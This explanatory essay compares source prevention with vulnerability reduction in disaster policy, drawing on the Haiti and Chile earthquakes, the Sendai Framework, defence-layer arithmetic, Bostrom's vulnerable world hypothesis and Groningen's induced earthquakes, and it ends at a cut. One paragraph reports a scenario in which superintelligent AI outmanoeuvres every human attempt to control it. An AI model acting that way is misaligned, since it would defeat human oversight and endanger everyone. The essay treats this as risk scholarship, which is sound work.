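# Reducing vulnerability or preventing human-made hazards at their source

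## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in disaster risk reduction

Disaster risk reduction is the branch of public policy that tries to lower losses from earthquakes, floods, storms, epidemics and industrial accidents before they happen. It aims to prevent new risk, reduce existing risk and manage what remains. Governments set its direction in the Sendai Framework, a non-binding United Nations agreement that runs from 2015 to 2030, and the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) helps them carry it out. The field developed around natural hazards. Because nobody can prevent an earthquake, its usual tools are construction codes, land-use plans, warning systems and evacuation drills, which are meant to protect the people and buildings at risk.

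Many of the threats that now worry governments, including engineered pathogens and advanced AI, come from human activity. Governments can stop, limit or redesign the activity that produces such a hazard (source prevention), as well as reduce the harm if the hazard occurs anyway (vulnerability reduction). Whether disaster policy can include source prevention depends on how its practitioners think about risk and on what governments wrote into the Sendai Framework.

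### The risk formula

UNDRR's *Hazard*, part of its official terminology, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. *Understanding disaster risk*, a page on UNDRR's information site PreventionWeb, defines exposure as the situation of people, housing, factories and other assets that lie where a hazard can reach them. It defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm. For example, a river in flood is a hazard, the houses on its floodplain are exposed, and mud walls and a lack of savings make the families inside vulnerable.

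PreventionWeb's *Hazard* combines the terms in a formula that appears all over the field:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Because hazard, exposure and vulnerability are multiplied, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. An earthquake under an empty desert harms nobody, and neither does a flood among houses on tall enough stilts. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues use a shorter version, R = H × V, in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, a chapter of their textbook *At Risk*. They call it a "pseudo-equation" and include the number of people exposed in vulnerability.

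The label is apt. There is no unit of hazard and no unit of vulnerability whose product would come out in deaths or dollars, and nothing guarantees that halving vulnerability halves the deaths. Engineers and insurers who need actual numbers do a longer calculation. They list the earthquakes that could happen, give each a yearly rate, estimate how hard each would shake every building, and work out what fraction of the building's value that shaking would destroy:

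Expected yearly loss = sum over earthquakes of [yearly rate × sum over buildings of (value × fraction lost at that shaking)]

Hazard here is a list of events with their rates, and vulnerability is a curve that gives the fraction lost at each level of ground shaking at a site. The two therefore cannot be reduced to single numbers and multiplied. The three-factor formula (hazard × exposure × vulnerability) is shorthand for a sum over these events, and a checklist of places to intervene.

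### Haiti and Chile in 2010

On 12 January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti, with its epicentre 25 km from the capital, Port-au-Prince. On 27 February a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of central Chile. Energy increases about 32 times with each whole step of magnitude, so the Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as the Haitian one. *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*, from Florida International University (FIU), compares the two under the headings of the risk formula, using loss figures from the international disaster database EM-DAT.

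| | Haiti | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Depth | 13 km | 35 km |
| Shaking on the Mercalli scale | VIII in Port-au-Prince, up to X elsewhere | VIII in Concepción |
| Population of the affected region | 4.5 million | 13.7 million |
| GDP per person, 2009 | $674 | $10,142 |
| Deaths | 222,570 | 562 |
| Damage, in 2015 dollars | $8.7 billion | $32.7 billion |

Chile had three times as many people as Haiti in the affected region and suffered nearly four times the financial damage, yet it lost a tiny fraction of the lives. FIU attributes the difference partly to crowding in Port-au-Prince, which had grown from about 800,000 people in the early 1980s to 2.5 million, but mostly to building standards and whether builders followed them. Haiti had almost no standards for its cinder-block and concrete homes and offices, and builders who considered hazards at all had cyclones in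 mind. Chile had a seismic code comparable to California's, with inspections. In *The Mw 8.8 Chile Earthquake of February 27, 2010* (2010), a reconnaissance team from the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, a professional society, cited unconfirmed estimates that four multi-storey concrete buildings had partly or wholly collapsed and about 50 more had severe damage. The official count in May was 521 dead, 124 of them from the tsunami, and 56 missing.

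But part of the difference lies in the hazard, and the magnitudes overstate the contrast between the two earthquakes. Lovett, in *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, reports seismologists' explanations. The Chilean earthquake began deep and offshore, and shaking weakens with both depth and horizontal distance. Very large earthquakes also put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, while vibrations of about one per second are best at knocking down walls. EERI cautioned that the Chilean epicentre was 200 miles from Santiago, so the capital's buildings had not yet faced their most severe test. The Mercalli scale grades the shaking at a particular place, so it gives a fairer comparison than magnitude does, and on that scale the shaking in Port-au-Prince and Concepción was equal.

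The death toll of the 2010 Haiti earthquake is disputed. In *Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010*, Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch (2013) surveyed 1,197 households in the capital a year after the earthquake, found 24 deaths per 1,000 people, and extrapolated to a total between 49,033 and 86,555. Their method misses any household in which nobody survived, so the estimate may be low. In *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll*, Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel (2013) started largely from the government's figures, corrected them for its overcount of destroyed buildings, and estimated about 137,000 deaths, within a range of 121,843 to 167,082. In *Haiti* (Los Angeles Times, 2011), members of another survey team estimated roughly 158,000 deaths in and around Port-au-Prince over six weeks. According to Daniell and colleagues, the government's count rose from 65,000 to 75,000 on 17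 January 2010 to 230,000 by 10 February. The prime minister raised it to 316,000 on the first anniversary without explanation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Daniell and colleagues calculated that this increase would have required crews to find another 327 bodies every day since the previous April.

Even the lowest of these numbers, 49,033 deaths, comes to about 1,100 per 100,000 people in the affected part of Haiti, using FIU's population figures. Chile's rate was about 4 per 100,000, counting the missing as dead, so Haiti's was some 260 times Chile's. After a generous allowance for depth, distance and slow vibrations, much of that gap is still left for vulnerability to explain.

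The hazard people are vulnerable to matters as much as how vulnerable they are. Poor people usually fare worse in disasters, and the slums of Port-au-Prince were heavily damaged, but Daniell and colleagues report fewer casualties there than the damage would suggest, because many slum homes had one storey and a sheet-metal roof. Luxury hotels and the headquarters of the UN mission collapsed. Doocy and colleagues found 33 deaths per 1,000 among people who lived in multi-storey buildings and 19 per 1,000 among those in single-storey ones. Other factors mattered in the Chilean tsunami. Coastal residents who remembered the 1960 wave, or had learned at school to treat strong shaking as a warning, mostly escaped, even though the navy cancelled the official alert. EERI reported that the largest single loss of life was among weekend campers on a river island at Constitución, which had no high ground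 and could be left only by boat.

### The view that disasters are not natural

The idea that people turn natural events into disasters is old. In 1756, a year after an earthquake destroyed Lisbon, Rousseau suggested in a letter to Voltaire that the city's crowding had added to the toll. The modern form of the idea dates from 1976, when Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters" in *Nature*. They reported a rise in disasters but saw no matching change in the earth or its climate, and they attributed the rise to the growing vulnerability of populations.

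Wisner and colleagues still relied on this argument in the second edition of *At Risk*, nearly three decades later. They wrote that researchers broadly agreed that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more frequent, while losses had risen too fast for better reporting alone to explain. The premise that hazards have not become more frequent still holds for earthquakes but looks much weaker for weather. By 2015, the governments that met in Sendai were describing many disasters as worse because of climate change.

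*At Risk* also contains the tradition's best-known model, pressure and release. In this model, a disaster occurs when people are caught between two pressures, a hazard and their own vulnerability. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues trace that vulnerability through a chain that starts with root causes deep in a society's history and economy, passes through "dynamic pressures" such as rapid urban growth or foreign debt, and ends in unsafe conditions on the ground. Haiti fits the model easily. A historically weak state would be a root cause, the tripling of Port-au-Prince in under thirty years a dynamic pressure, and badly built concrete houses the unsafe condition. "Release" means relieving the pressure by working back up the chain, starting with better construction, then addressing the growth of the city, and then the state.

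The hazard side of the model has no such chain. In *At Risk*, a hazard is a natural event, and the book deliberately treats such events as secondary causes of disaster. This was sensible for earthquakes, whose causes nobody can control. But a release of toxic gas or a laboratory pathogen has its own root causes and dynamic pressures, in what companies earn, what funders reward and what regulators permit, and one could draw the same chain for those.

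PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk reduction and disaster risk management* states the field's practical conclusion that, because "we cannot reduce the severity of natural hazards", the main opportunity lies in reducing vulnerability and exposure. Accordingly, its example of prevention is relocating people away from a hazard area, and its examples of mitigation, which in disaster policy means lessening a hazard's impacts, are flood defences and building codes. PreventionWeb's *Stop writing about Natural Disasters* likewise says that disasters can be prevented even though many hazards cannot. This reasoning is sound for natural hazards, but where people can reduce a hazard's severity or keep it from arising, it no longer gives a reason to begin with vulnerability.

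### What governments agreed in Sendai

Government delegations adopted the *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* in Japan in March 2015, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that June. On a first reading, the text (UN General Assembly, 2015) is broad enough to cover any threat. Paragraph 15 applies it to disasters from "natural or man-made hazards", whether large or small, sudden or slow, and explicitly includes environmental, technological and biological hazards.

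The goal in paragraph 17 is narrower. Governments undertake to prevent new disaster risk and reduce existing risk through measures that "prevent and reduce hazard exposure and vulnerability to disaster", improve preparedness for response and recovery, and thereby strengthen resilience. With no comma after "hazard", the phrase "hazard exposure" means exposure to hazards. The measures therefore act on exposure and vulnerability, but not on hazard, the third factor in the risk formula.

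Paragraph 6 of the Sendai Framework calls for work to "reduce exposure and vulnerability, thus preventing the creation of new disaster risks". The word "thus" implies that new risks come from exposure and vulnerability, as when someone builds on a flood plain or lets a slum grow on a slope. This leaves out risks that come from new hazards, as when someone builds a new kind of hazardous machine in a safe place. The seven global targets in paragraph 18 leave them out too. Four of the targets count losses: deaths, people affected, economic damage, and harm to infrastructure and services. The other three concern national strategies, international cooperation and early warning. A country could double the number of dangerous activities on its territory and still meet every target until one of those activities went wrong.

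Climate change is the most prominent hazard driver that people could reduce at its source, but the Sendai Framework leaves it to the UN climate convention. Under paragraph 13, governments are to address climate change as a driver of disaster risk "while respecting the mandate" of that convention, and a footnote keeps climate issues within the convention's remit. Armed conflict is also outside the framework's scope, since UNDRR excludes it from its official definition of an anthropogenic hazard.

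There is considerable evidence against this reading. The UN General Assembly's text repeats the definition of hazard from the previous agreement, the 2005 Hyogo Framework, and that definition already included human activity and technological hazards. Paragraph 6 calls for accountability for creating disaster risk, which might in principle apply to the owner of a dangerous plant as well as the developer of a flood plain. Paragraph 23 lists the characteristics of hazards among the things policy should be based on. Under paragraph 27(d), governments should secure high levels of compliance with existing safety provisions, including environmental and health and safety standards as well as building codes. A regulator who enforces a safety standard inside a chemical works is acting on the source of a hazard.

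UN officials have also read the text in this wider way. According to a UNDRR guide to man-made and technological hazards, paragraph 15 leaves "no doubt" that governments must address hazards comprehensively. UNDRR's *The DRR glossary* describes the current UN hazard list as having 282 profiles of eight types. In PreventionWeb's *The ethos of the Sendai Framework must continue to evolve*, a former head of the UN's disaster risk work summarises the core message as reducing existing risks and not creating new ones.

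The claim that disaster policy treats hazards as given is wrong about the policy's definitions and scope, but largely right about its goal, its targets and most of the measures it recommends. The provisions that do address hazards at their source are weak. The framework calls for accountability but places no duty on anyone in particular and creates no body to enforce it. Paragraph 27(d) relies on sectoral laws that other institutions have to write, such as the rules for industrial plants. Where those laws are strong, the framework adds encouragement. Where no law yet covers an activity, it gives governments little guidance on how or when to restrict it.

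### When recovery may fail

The framework uses earlier UN terminology to define resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, accommodate and recover from the effects of a hazard. Recovery is also part of one of the four priorities for action, along with preparedness and response, under the motto "Build Back Better". This is reasonable for earthquakes. Haiti lost a large part of its capital, but the world outside was intact and could help. Doocy and colleagues note that the relief and recovery operation had reached an estimated $4.5 billion by October 2010.

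Some human-made hazards could do damage on a global scale. In the UNDRR briefing note *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) distinguish two classes of risk. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control. Such a disaster could kill at least a tenth of the world's population or alter the course of humanity, but recovery would remain possible. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible worldwide collapse of society.

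The threshold of a tenth of the population is a convention, which Stauffer and colleagues call arbitrary. Some researchers prefer a quarter of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. Critics add that the definition sets no period within which the deaths must occur, and that it neglects damage to societies and ecosystems that may determine whether a shock becomes a catastrophe. The note puts deaths from COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million, around 0.1 per cent of humanity, so a global catastrophe in this sense would be at least a hundred times larger.

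In a global catastrophe, several things that disaster policy relies on may fail at once. Wisner and colleagues define a disaster as an event after which the victims are unlikely to recover without external aid, but if every country is a victim, none can send that aid. Exposure is also hard to reduce when a hazard can reach the whole planet, because people have few refuges to move to. Chile developed its building code over a long series of earthquakes, as engineers studied the damage from each one, whereas an existential catastrophe would allow no second attempt. Stauffer and colleagues find that the worst hazards share several traits, including the capacity to bypass established response and recovery, and they judge that present institutions suit events of known frequency and manageable severity.

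A global catastrophe would leave survivors, and seed stores, spare transformers or food reserves could affect how many more people died and how soon societies rebuilt, although nobody has tested such plans at that scale. Measures that only speed up rebuilding are useless against extinction or permanent collapse. There, vulnerability reduction has to keep the damage from becoming irreversible, for instance by stopping a pathogen from spreading or by keeping part of the population out of its reach.

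## How to compare work on the source with work on vulnerability

A ban on a dangerous experiment and a well-stocked refuge can both lower the chance of human extinction, the ban by preventing a catastrophe and the refuge by helping people survive one. Governments need a common measure of what each achieves so that they can divide money and political effort between them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) provides one, based on the stages at which people could still stop the process leading to extinction.

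### Three defence layers

They call these stages defence layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. A risk has to get past all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability p that it does so within some period, such as the years to 2100, is:

p = c × g × e

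Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The equation resembles the risk formula (hazard × exposure × vulnerability), but its factors are probabilities, so multiplying them gives the chance that all three events happen in succession.

Source prevention belongs to the first layer, and vulnerability reduction makes up most of the other two. The match is not exact. For example, a regulator who shuts a leaking plant after the first deaths is acting on the source, but in this scheme that counts as response. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) uses "response" only for emergency services and public assistance during and just after a disaster, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include preparations made years earlier. By "resilience"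 they usually mean only humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe.

### Which factor to halve

For a risk with the invented values c = 0.10, g = 0.20 and e = 0.01, p is 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. Halving any one factor halves p.

The absolute size of a cut is a poor guide to its value. Cutting e by 0.005, from 0.01 to 0.005, halves p, while cutting c by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.095, lowers p by only 5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing relative changes and asking which factor one could halve the most times with the available resources.

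If extinction is all that matters, the three halvings are worth the same. They look different once one counts the lesser disasters along the way:

| | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Halve c (prevention) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Halve g (response) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Halve e (resilience) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

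Halving c halves the chance of every kind of disaster, while halving e doesn't change the chance of a global catastrophe. If the two cost the same, prevention is the better choice for anyone who cares about more than extinction.

A hazard that rarely gets loose but is very hard to fight or survive once it does might have c = 0.02, g = 0.9 and e = 0.9 (again, invented values). The chance of extinction is then 0.0162. Cutting g to 0.8 lowers it to 0.0144, while cutting c to 0.01 lowers it to 0.0081. The cut in g is ten times as large in absolute terms but reduces the chance of extinction by less than a quarter as much. To match the halving of c through response alone, g would have to fall to 0.45, so the response would have to work 55% of the time instead of 10%.

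This does not make prevention the better investment in every such case, because the equation leaves out costs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that a probability close to 100 per cent may be much harder to halve than a small one. For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe at all, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so they would spend nothing on response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food production. Their reasoning is convincing for asteroids but less reliable as a general rule. A probability may be near 100 per cent because nobody has yet tried to lower it, while one of 2 per cent may be hard to lower further because expensive safeguards have already achieved the easy reductions.

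Diminishing returns also mean that a large budget should usually be spread over several layers. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on any layer halves its factor, and a second billion cuts what remains by only a fifth. Two billion on one layer would leave 40 per cent of the original risk (0.5 × 0.8), while a billion on each of two layers would leave 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5). A government with only one billion should still spend it all on the layer where it does the most good. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend defence in depth only for those who can spend a fairly large amount in total.

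The halving rule is convenient because we can apply it without knowing p. If a new containment rule would stop half of all escapes from laboratories, it would halve the risk of extinction from such escapes, whatever the values of g and e. But comparing risks requires actual values, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not address that problem.

They also leave out interactions between layers. Their example is traffic restrictions in a pandemic, which might slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment. The equation still holds in such a case, but lowering g may also change e. Disasters can interact too. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there. The congestion prevented pilots from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, a global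 catastrophe might weaken the defences against a second one.

### Many paths to the same end

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) starts from the premise that humanity faces many risks at once. Liu, Lauta and Maas criticize existential risk researchers for concentrating on hazards, especially single events that could directly kill everyone. They write that such an event would be enough to end humanity but isn't necessary, because a society can also decline slowly or become so fragile that a minor shock brings it down. Their examples of vulnerability include dependence on a few staple crops, security flaws in computer chips used worldwide, and public distrust that undermines disaster relief.

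Removing one hazard leaves the others in place. Liu and colleagues write that preventing nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if social strife or ecological collapse led to the same outcome decades later. By contrast, better institutions or a more varied food supply could help against many hazards, including some nobody has thought of.

How much this favours work on vulnerability depends on how evenly the risk is spread. If five hazards each had a 0.002 chance of causing extinction, the total would be about 0.010. Eliminating one would leave 0.008, while a food reserve that lowered e by a quarter for every hazard would do slightly better, leaving 0.0075. But if one hazard accounted for 0.006 and the other four for 0.001 each, eliminating the largest would leave 0.004, and the food reserve would still leave 0.0075. These numbers are invented too, and the real distribution is disputed.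 People who think one or two technologies account for most of the danger have good reason to concentrate on those technologies.

Liu and colleagues also warn of false security, because politicians who lack the will for costly reforms may adopt a simple technical fix and treat the problem as solved. They present this as a possibility and have not measured it. The warning applies to both kinds of work, because of the two simple fixes they mention, subsidies for technical research on AI safety address the source and greater capacity to make vaccines reduces vulnerability.

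### Hazards that defeat every defence

They make an exception for a small group of hazards so extreme that they "can only be addressed by managing the hazard head-on". Their two examples are the end of a computer simulation in which, on a speculative theory, humanity might be living, and a high-energy physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this part of space uninhabitable. Only the experiment has a source that people could control.

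The first nuclear test is the closest historical case of a hazard that could only be prevented at its source. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. No shelter would have helped, so Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations. They indicated that ignition would not occur, and the 1945 test bore them out. When prevention is the only protection, safety depends on such calculations, and they can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, physicists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

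Very few technological threats belong to this group on a strict reading. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that the worldwide system of trade, infrastructure and institutions mediates almost all global catastrophic risk. Their example of an exception is vacuum collapse, in which empty space would change state and destroy everything in it. Nuclear war does not qualify, because its death toll would depend partly on food supplies. A typical pandemic does not qualify either, because it would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples to kill everyone directly.

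Advanced AI is harder to classify. In the standard scenario, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a superintelligent system outmanoeuvres every human attempt to control it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an agent trying to reach everybody could anticipate people's plans for survival. If either description is right, g and e would be close to 1 because the hazard adapts to the defences. This would put AI near the exception, even though no law of physics rules out a defence. But Liu and colleagues also list ways in which weaker AI could contribute to a catastrophe, such as exposing nuclear forces that their owners had thought secure or spreading propaganda, and better institutions would help with those.

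It is more useful to treat the exception as one end of a scale, where no amount of money can lower g or e. The second invented hazard above, with both at 0.9, is close to that end. Many real threats may fall somewhere in between, and placing them requires evidence about how well particular defences work.

### The case for controlling dangerous inventions

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for strong control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree, or mixed), and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually draw a black ball, a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present forms of government. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population,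 or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Despite the word "vulnerable", his main remedies act on the people who might create the hazard. How much control they would need depends on who those people are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify human-made risks by the number of people it takes to create them and by what those people know and intend:

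| | Few people create the risk | Many people create the risk |
|---|---|---|
| They do not foresee the harm | A new technology with an unknown danger | Asbestos, before people learned that it caused disease |
| They foresee the harm but do not intend it | The escape of a pathogen from a laboratory | Greenhouse gas emissions that each country leaves others to cut |
| They intend the harm | The release of a virus by terrorists | War |

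Bostrom's most worrying scenario belongs in the bottom left-hand cell. In it, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method. Restrictions on materials would fail because glass and metal are everywhere, and the threat of punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. If even a tiny fraction of the population used the method, many cities would be destroyed.

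Persuading most potential attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows whether destroying civilisation with a future weapon would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. If the number required is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range, halving the number of potential attackers moves their number down by only 0.3 of a step (10 to the power 0.3 is about 2). Over a range of three to six steps, that lowers the risk by roughly 5 to 10 per cent, which is also the reduction Bostrom considers plausible. Halving the number of potential attackers is therefore very different from halving c.

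He favours holding back particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, while speeding up protective technologies. Even if a dangerous invention is bound to arrive, delaying it may give people time to develop a defence first, so restraint at the source and work on vulnerability can complement each other. He does not recommend halting technological development in general, which he considers unrealistic and potentially an existential catastrophe itself.

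For the worst cases, however, he concludes that a general solution would need policing good enough to stop practically every attempt at mass destruction and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. No government now has either. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software analyzes the recordings and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. Other dangers would need less intrusion. Greenhouse gases, for example, accumulate slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

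*Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a page on an online forum, describes a counterpart to this idea that concerns vulnerability. The fragile world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough for complete collapse is almost certain. Watching potential terrorists would do little to reduce that risk. If the hypothesis is right, the remedy has to include spare capacity and simpler connections between systems.

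### Dangers of the control itself

Bostrom lists serious objections to his own remedies. Surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit an alternative. He considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because it would take years to build and a threat might appear within days. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler would only have to switch on. He concludes that his hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not try to settle whether other considerations outweigh it.

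Critics doubt that the power would stay with people who can be trusted with it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that protecting humanity could fall to "a global security elite" that extends existing hierarchies between countries. They add that emergency measures against risks have no obvious limit, because a risk, unlike a direct and looming threat, is only a condition that might allow harm later. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the harm a remedy may do. They think that some people will like the idea of universal surveillance and others will be appalled by it, and that a small group of researchers should not decide for everyone whether its dangers are acceptable.

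The equation p = c × g × e would leave out much of this harm. A permanent world tyranny need not kill everyone, so a policy could lower p while making such a tyranny more likely.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that oppression also creates the people surveillance is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. The mechanism is plausible, but a fictional example doesn't show how common it is. By the arithmetic above, even doubling the number of potential attackers might raise the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, so abuse of power seems the more serious objection.

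These objections apply most strongly to watching whole populations, and much less to inspecting a few factories or laboratories. Bostrom himself suggests that governments might prudently begin with narrow measures, such as tracking key biological equipment and checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories.

### What counts as the source

Ćirković also objects that Bostrom's policing comes too late. He would rather "work on the problem at the source", by which he means steering technological development with the help of a map of where the dangerous inventions lie. But steering and policing both intervene in the same chain of causes, at different points, and a police officer who arrests a bomb-maker would also claim to be acting at the source.

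Whether a measure counts as source prevention or vulnerability reduction depends on whose risk one is assessing. When a power grid operator protects its transformers against solar storms, it reduces the grid's vulnerability. For a hospital that depends on the grid, the hazard is a blackout, and the operator has prevented it at the source. If the hospital buys a generator, it reduces its own vulnerability to blackouts. For a patient on a ventilator, the hazard is the ventilator stopping, and the hospital has prevented that at the source.

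Climate change has several sources in this sense. Arnscheidt and colleagues observe that a small number of companies extract the fossil fuels behind most carbon dioxide emissions, that the economic system makes this profitable, and that demand comes from the constrained choices of billions of people. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hazard. Liu and colleagues list AI and synthetic biology as forms of exposure, although most other researchers would call them hazards.

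Comparing the two kinds of work requires first specifying the hazard. If the hazard is the release of a pathogen, laboratory rules count as prevention at the source, and vaccines and hospital beds count as vulnerability reduction. The comparison also requires identifying whose activity produces the hazard, because that determines who could stop it.

Intervening further up the chain leaves more time to act, but it usually interferes with more people and more harmless activity, so it is not always better. In the glass-and-battery bomb scenario, Bostrom imagines the United States banning nuclear physics outside secure government facilities. The government would have to close every university physics department, and the banned physicists would guess at the secret behind the ban until some of them worked it out.

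### Five questions for each case

The choice between working on the source and working on vulnerability depends on five questions. Three correspond to the terms c, g and e in the equation. The other two concern costs, which the equation doesn't include.

1. Can anyone control the source? This depends on how many people can create the hazard, whether an authority can see what they are doing, and whether it has the power to stop them. Legal liability can encourage caution, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that it also gives people a motive to conceal dangers.
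2. Does defence work? What matters is how fast the harm spreads compared with how fast people can detect it and respond, and whether the hazard can adapt. Past performance against a similar hazard is better evidence than a plan.
3. Is recovery possible? After a worldwide disaster, with no outside help, that would depend on what the survivors still had and knew.
4. Who pays? The owners of a dangerous activity may take the profit while their neighbours, or people not yet born, bear the risk. Compulsory insurance can shift part of the cost back to the owners, but only for losses that an insurer could actually cover.
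5. What would people lose through restraint? A ban on laser enrichment of uranium might make nuclear power slightly more expensive than it could have been. A ban on a broad field of biology could cost lives by delaying vaccines, including vaccines against the next natural pandemic.

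## Earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen

Unlike the earthquakes in Haiti and Chile, those in the Dutch province of Groningen were induced, meaning that human activity caused them. The Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), owned by Shell and ExxonMobil, extracted gas there from 1963 to 2023, causing about 1,600 earthquakes. The government could reduce the hazard by limiting extraction and reduce vulnerability by strengthening houses. It put off limiting extraction for years and strengthened houses slowly, so thousands of residents were still waiting for safe homes after the wells had closed.

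### How extraction makes faults slip

The Dutch mines regulator, State Supervision of Mines (SodM), describes the mechanism in *Staat van de veiligheid i.v.m. voormalige gaswinning Groningen-gasveld*, its report on 2025. The gas lies about three kilometres down, in the pores of a brick-like rock, and its pressure helps hold up the layers above. As NAM removed gas, the pressure fell and the grains of rock had to carry more of the weight. The grains moved closer together (compaction), and the surface has sunk by about 40 cm so far in the middle of the field. The falling pressure and the compaction also put stress on old faults. When the stress becomes too great, the two sides of a fault slide past each other, and if they slide suddenly, the ground shakes.

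*On the origin of exponential growth in induced earthquakes in Groningen* (2016) reports that gas pressure in the reservoir fell from about 350 bar in 1959 to 150 bar in 2000 and under 100 bar by 2016. Three kilometres of typical rock press down with roughly 650 bar, so the load on the rock grains rose from about 300 bar to more than 550 bar.

The earthquakes are small by international standards but do more damage than expected for their magnitude, because they start close to the surface and Groningen's soft clay and peat can amplify the shaking. The strongest had a magnitude of 3.6, but its peak ground shaking was as strong as that of the natural magnitude 5.8 earthquake at Roermond in 1992, which released about 2,000 times as much energy.

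### From the first tremors to Huizinge

*Groningers before Gas*, the February 2023 report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, reconstructs the history of the extraction from 631,500 digital documents and 69 public hearings. Residents felt light tremors in 1976. After an earthquake near Assen in 1986, a local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, blamed gas extraction, and a NAM spokesman dismissed the idea as a fairy tale. NAM and the national weather and earthquake institute, KNMI, accepted the link only in 1993. In 1990 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had put the chance of an induced earthquake of magnitude 3 or more within fifty years at less than 10 per cent. One struck at Hoeksmeer in 2003.

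They then underestimated how strong the earthquakes could become. In 2004 KNMI set the maximum at magnitude 3.9. It calculated a 16 per cent chance of a stronger earthquake, but a former NAM director told the inquiry that he had read 3.9 as "a solid upper limit". If the earthquakes could do no worse than crack walls, NAM could pay for the damage with a small part of its revenue, and nobody needed to reduce production.

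That view ended with the magnitude 3.6 earthquake at Huizinge in August 2012. Two SodM employees reanalysed the earthquakes from the Groningen field alone and found that the data were too limited to establish a maximum magnitude. In January 2013 SodM warned that people could be hurt and advised cutting production as far and as fast as was realistic.

Gas production in Groningen rose to 54 billion cubic metres in 2013. The economics minister, Henk Kamp, commissioned fourteen studies and imposed no cut that year. His ministry's main argument was security of supply, because Dutch boilers and cookers depended on Groningen gas, which has a lower calorific value than most other gas. But GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, had told the ministry in November 2012 that 20 billion cubic metres from other fields could be converted to Groningen quality, and estimated that 27 billion from Groningen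 would be enough. By that estimate, half of the 2013 production was not needed for security of supply. Civil servants did not pass this information to the minister.

The committee concluded that money was the deciding factor. The state's gas revenue was €15.3 billion in 2013, and GasTerra's supervisory board rated the year's sales performance ten out of ten. The oil companies also worried that if the government accepted that less extraction was safer, there would be no obvious level above zero at which to stop cutting.

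### Closing the field

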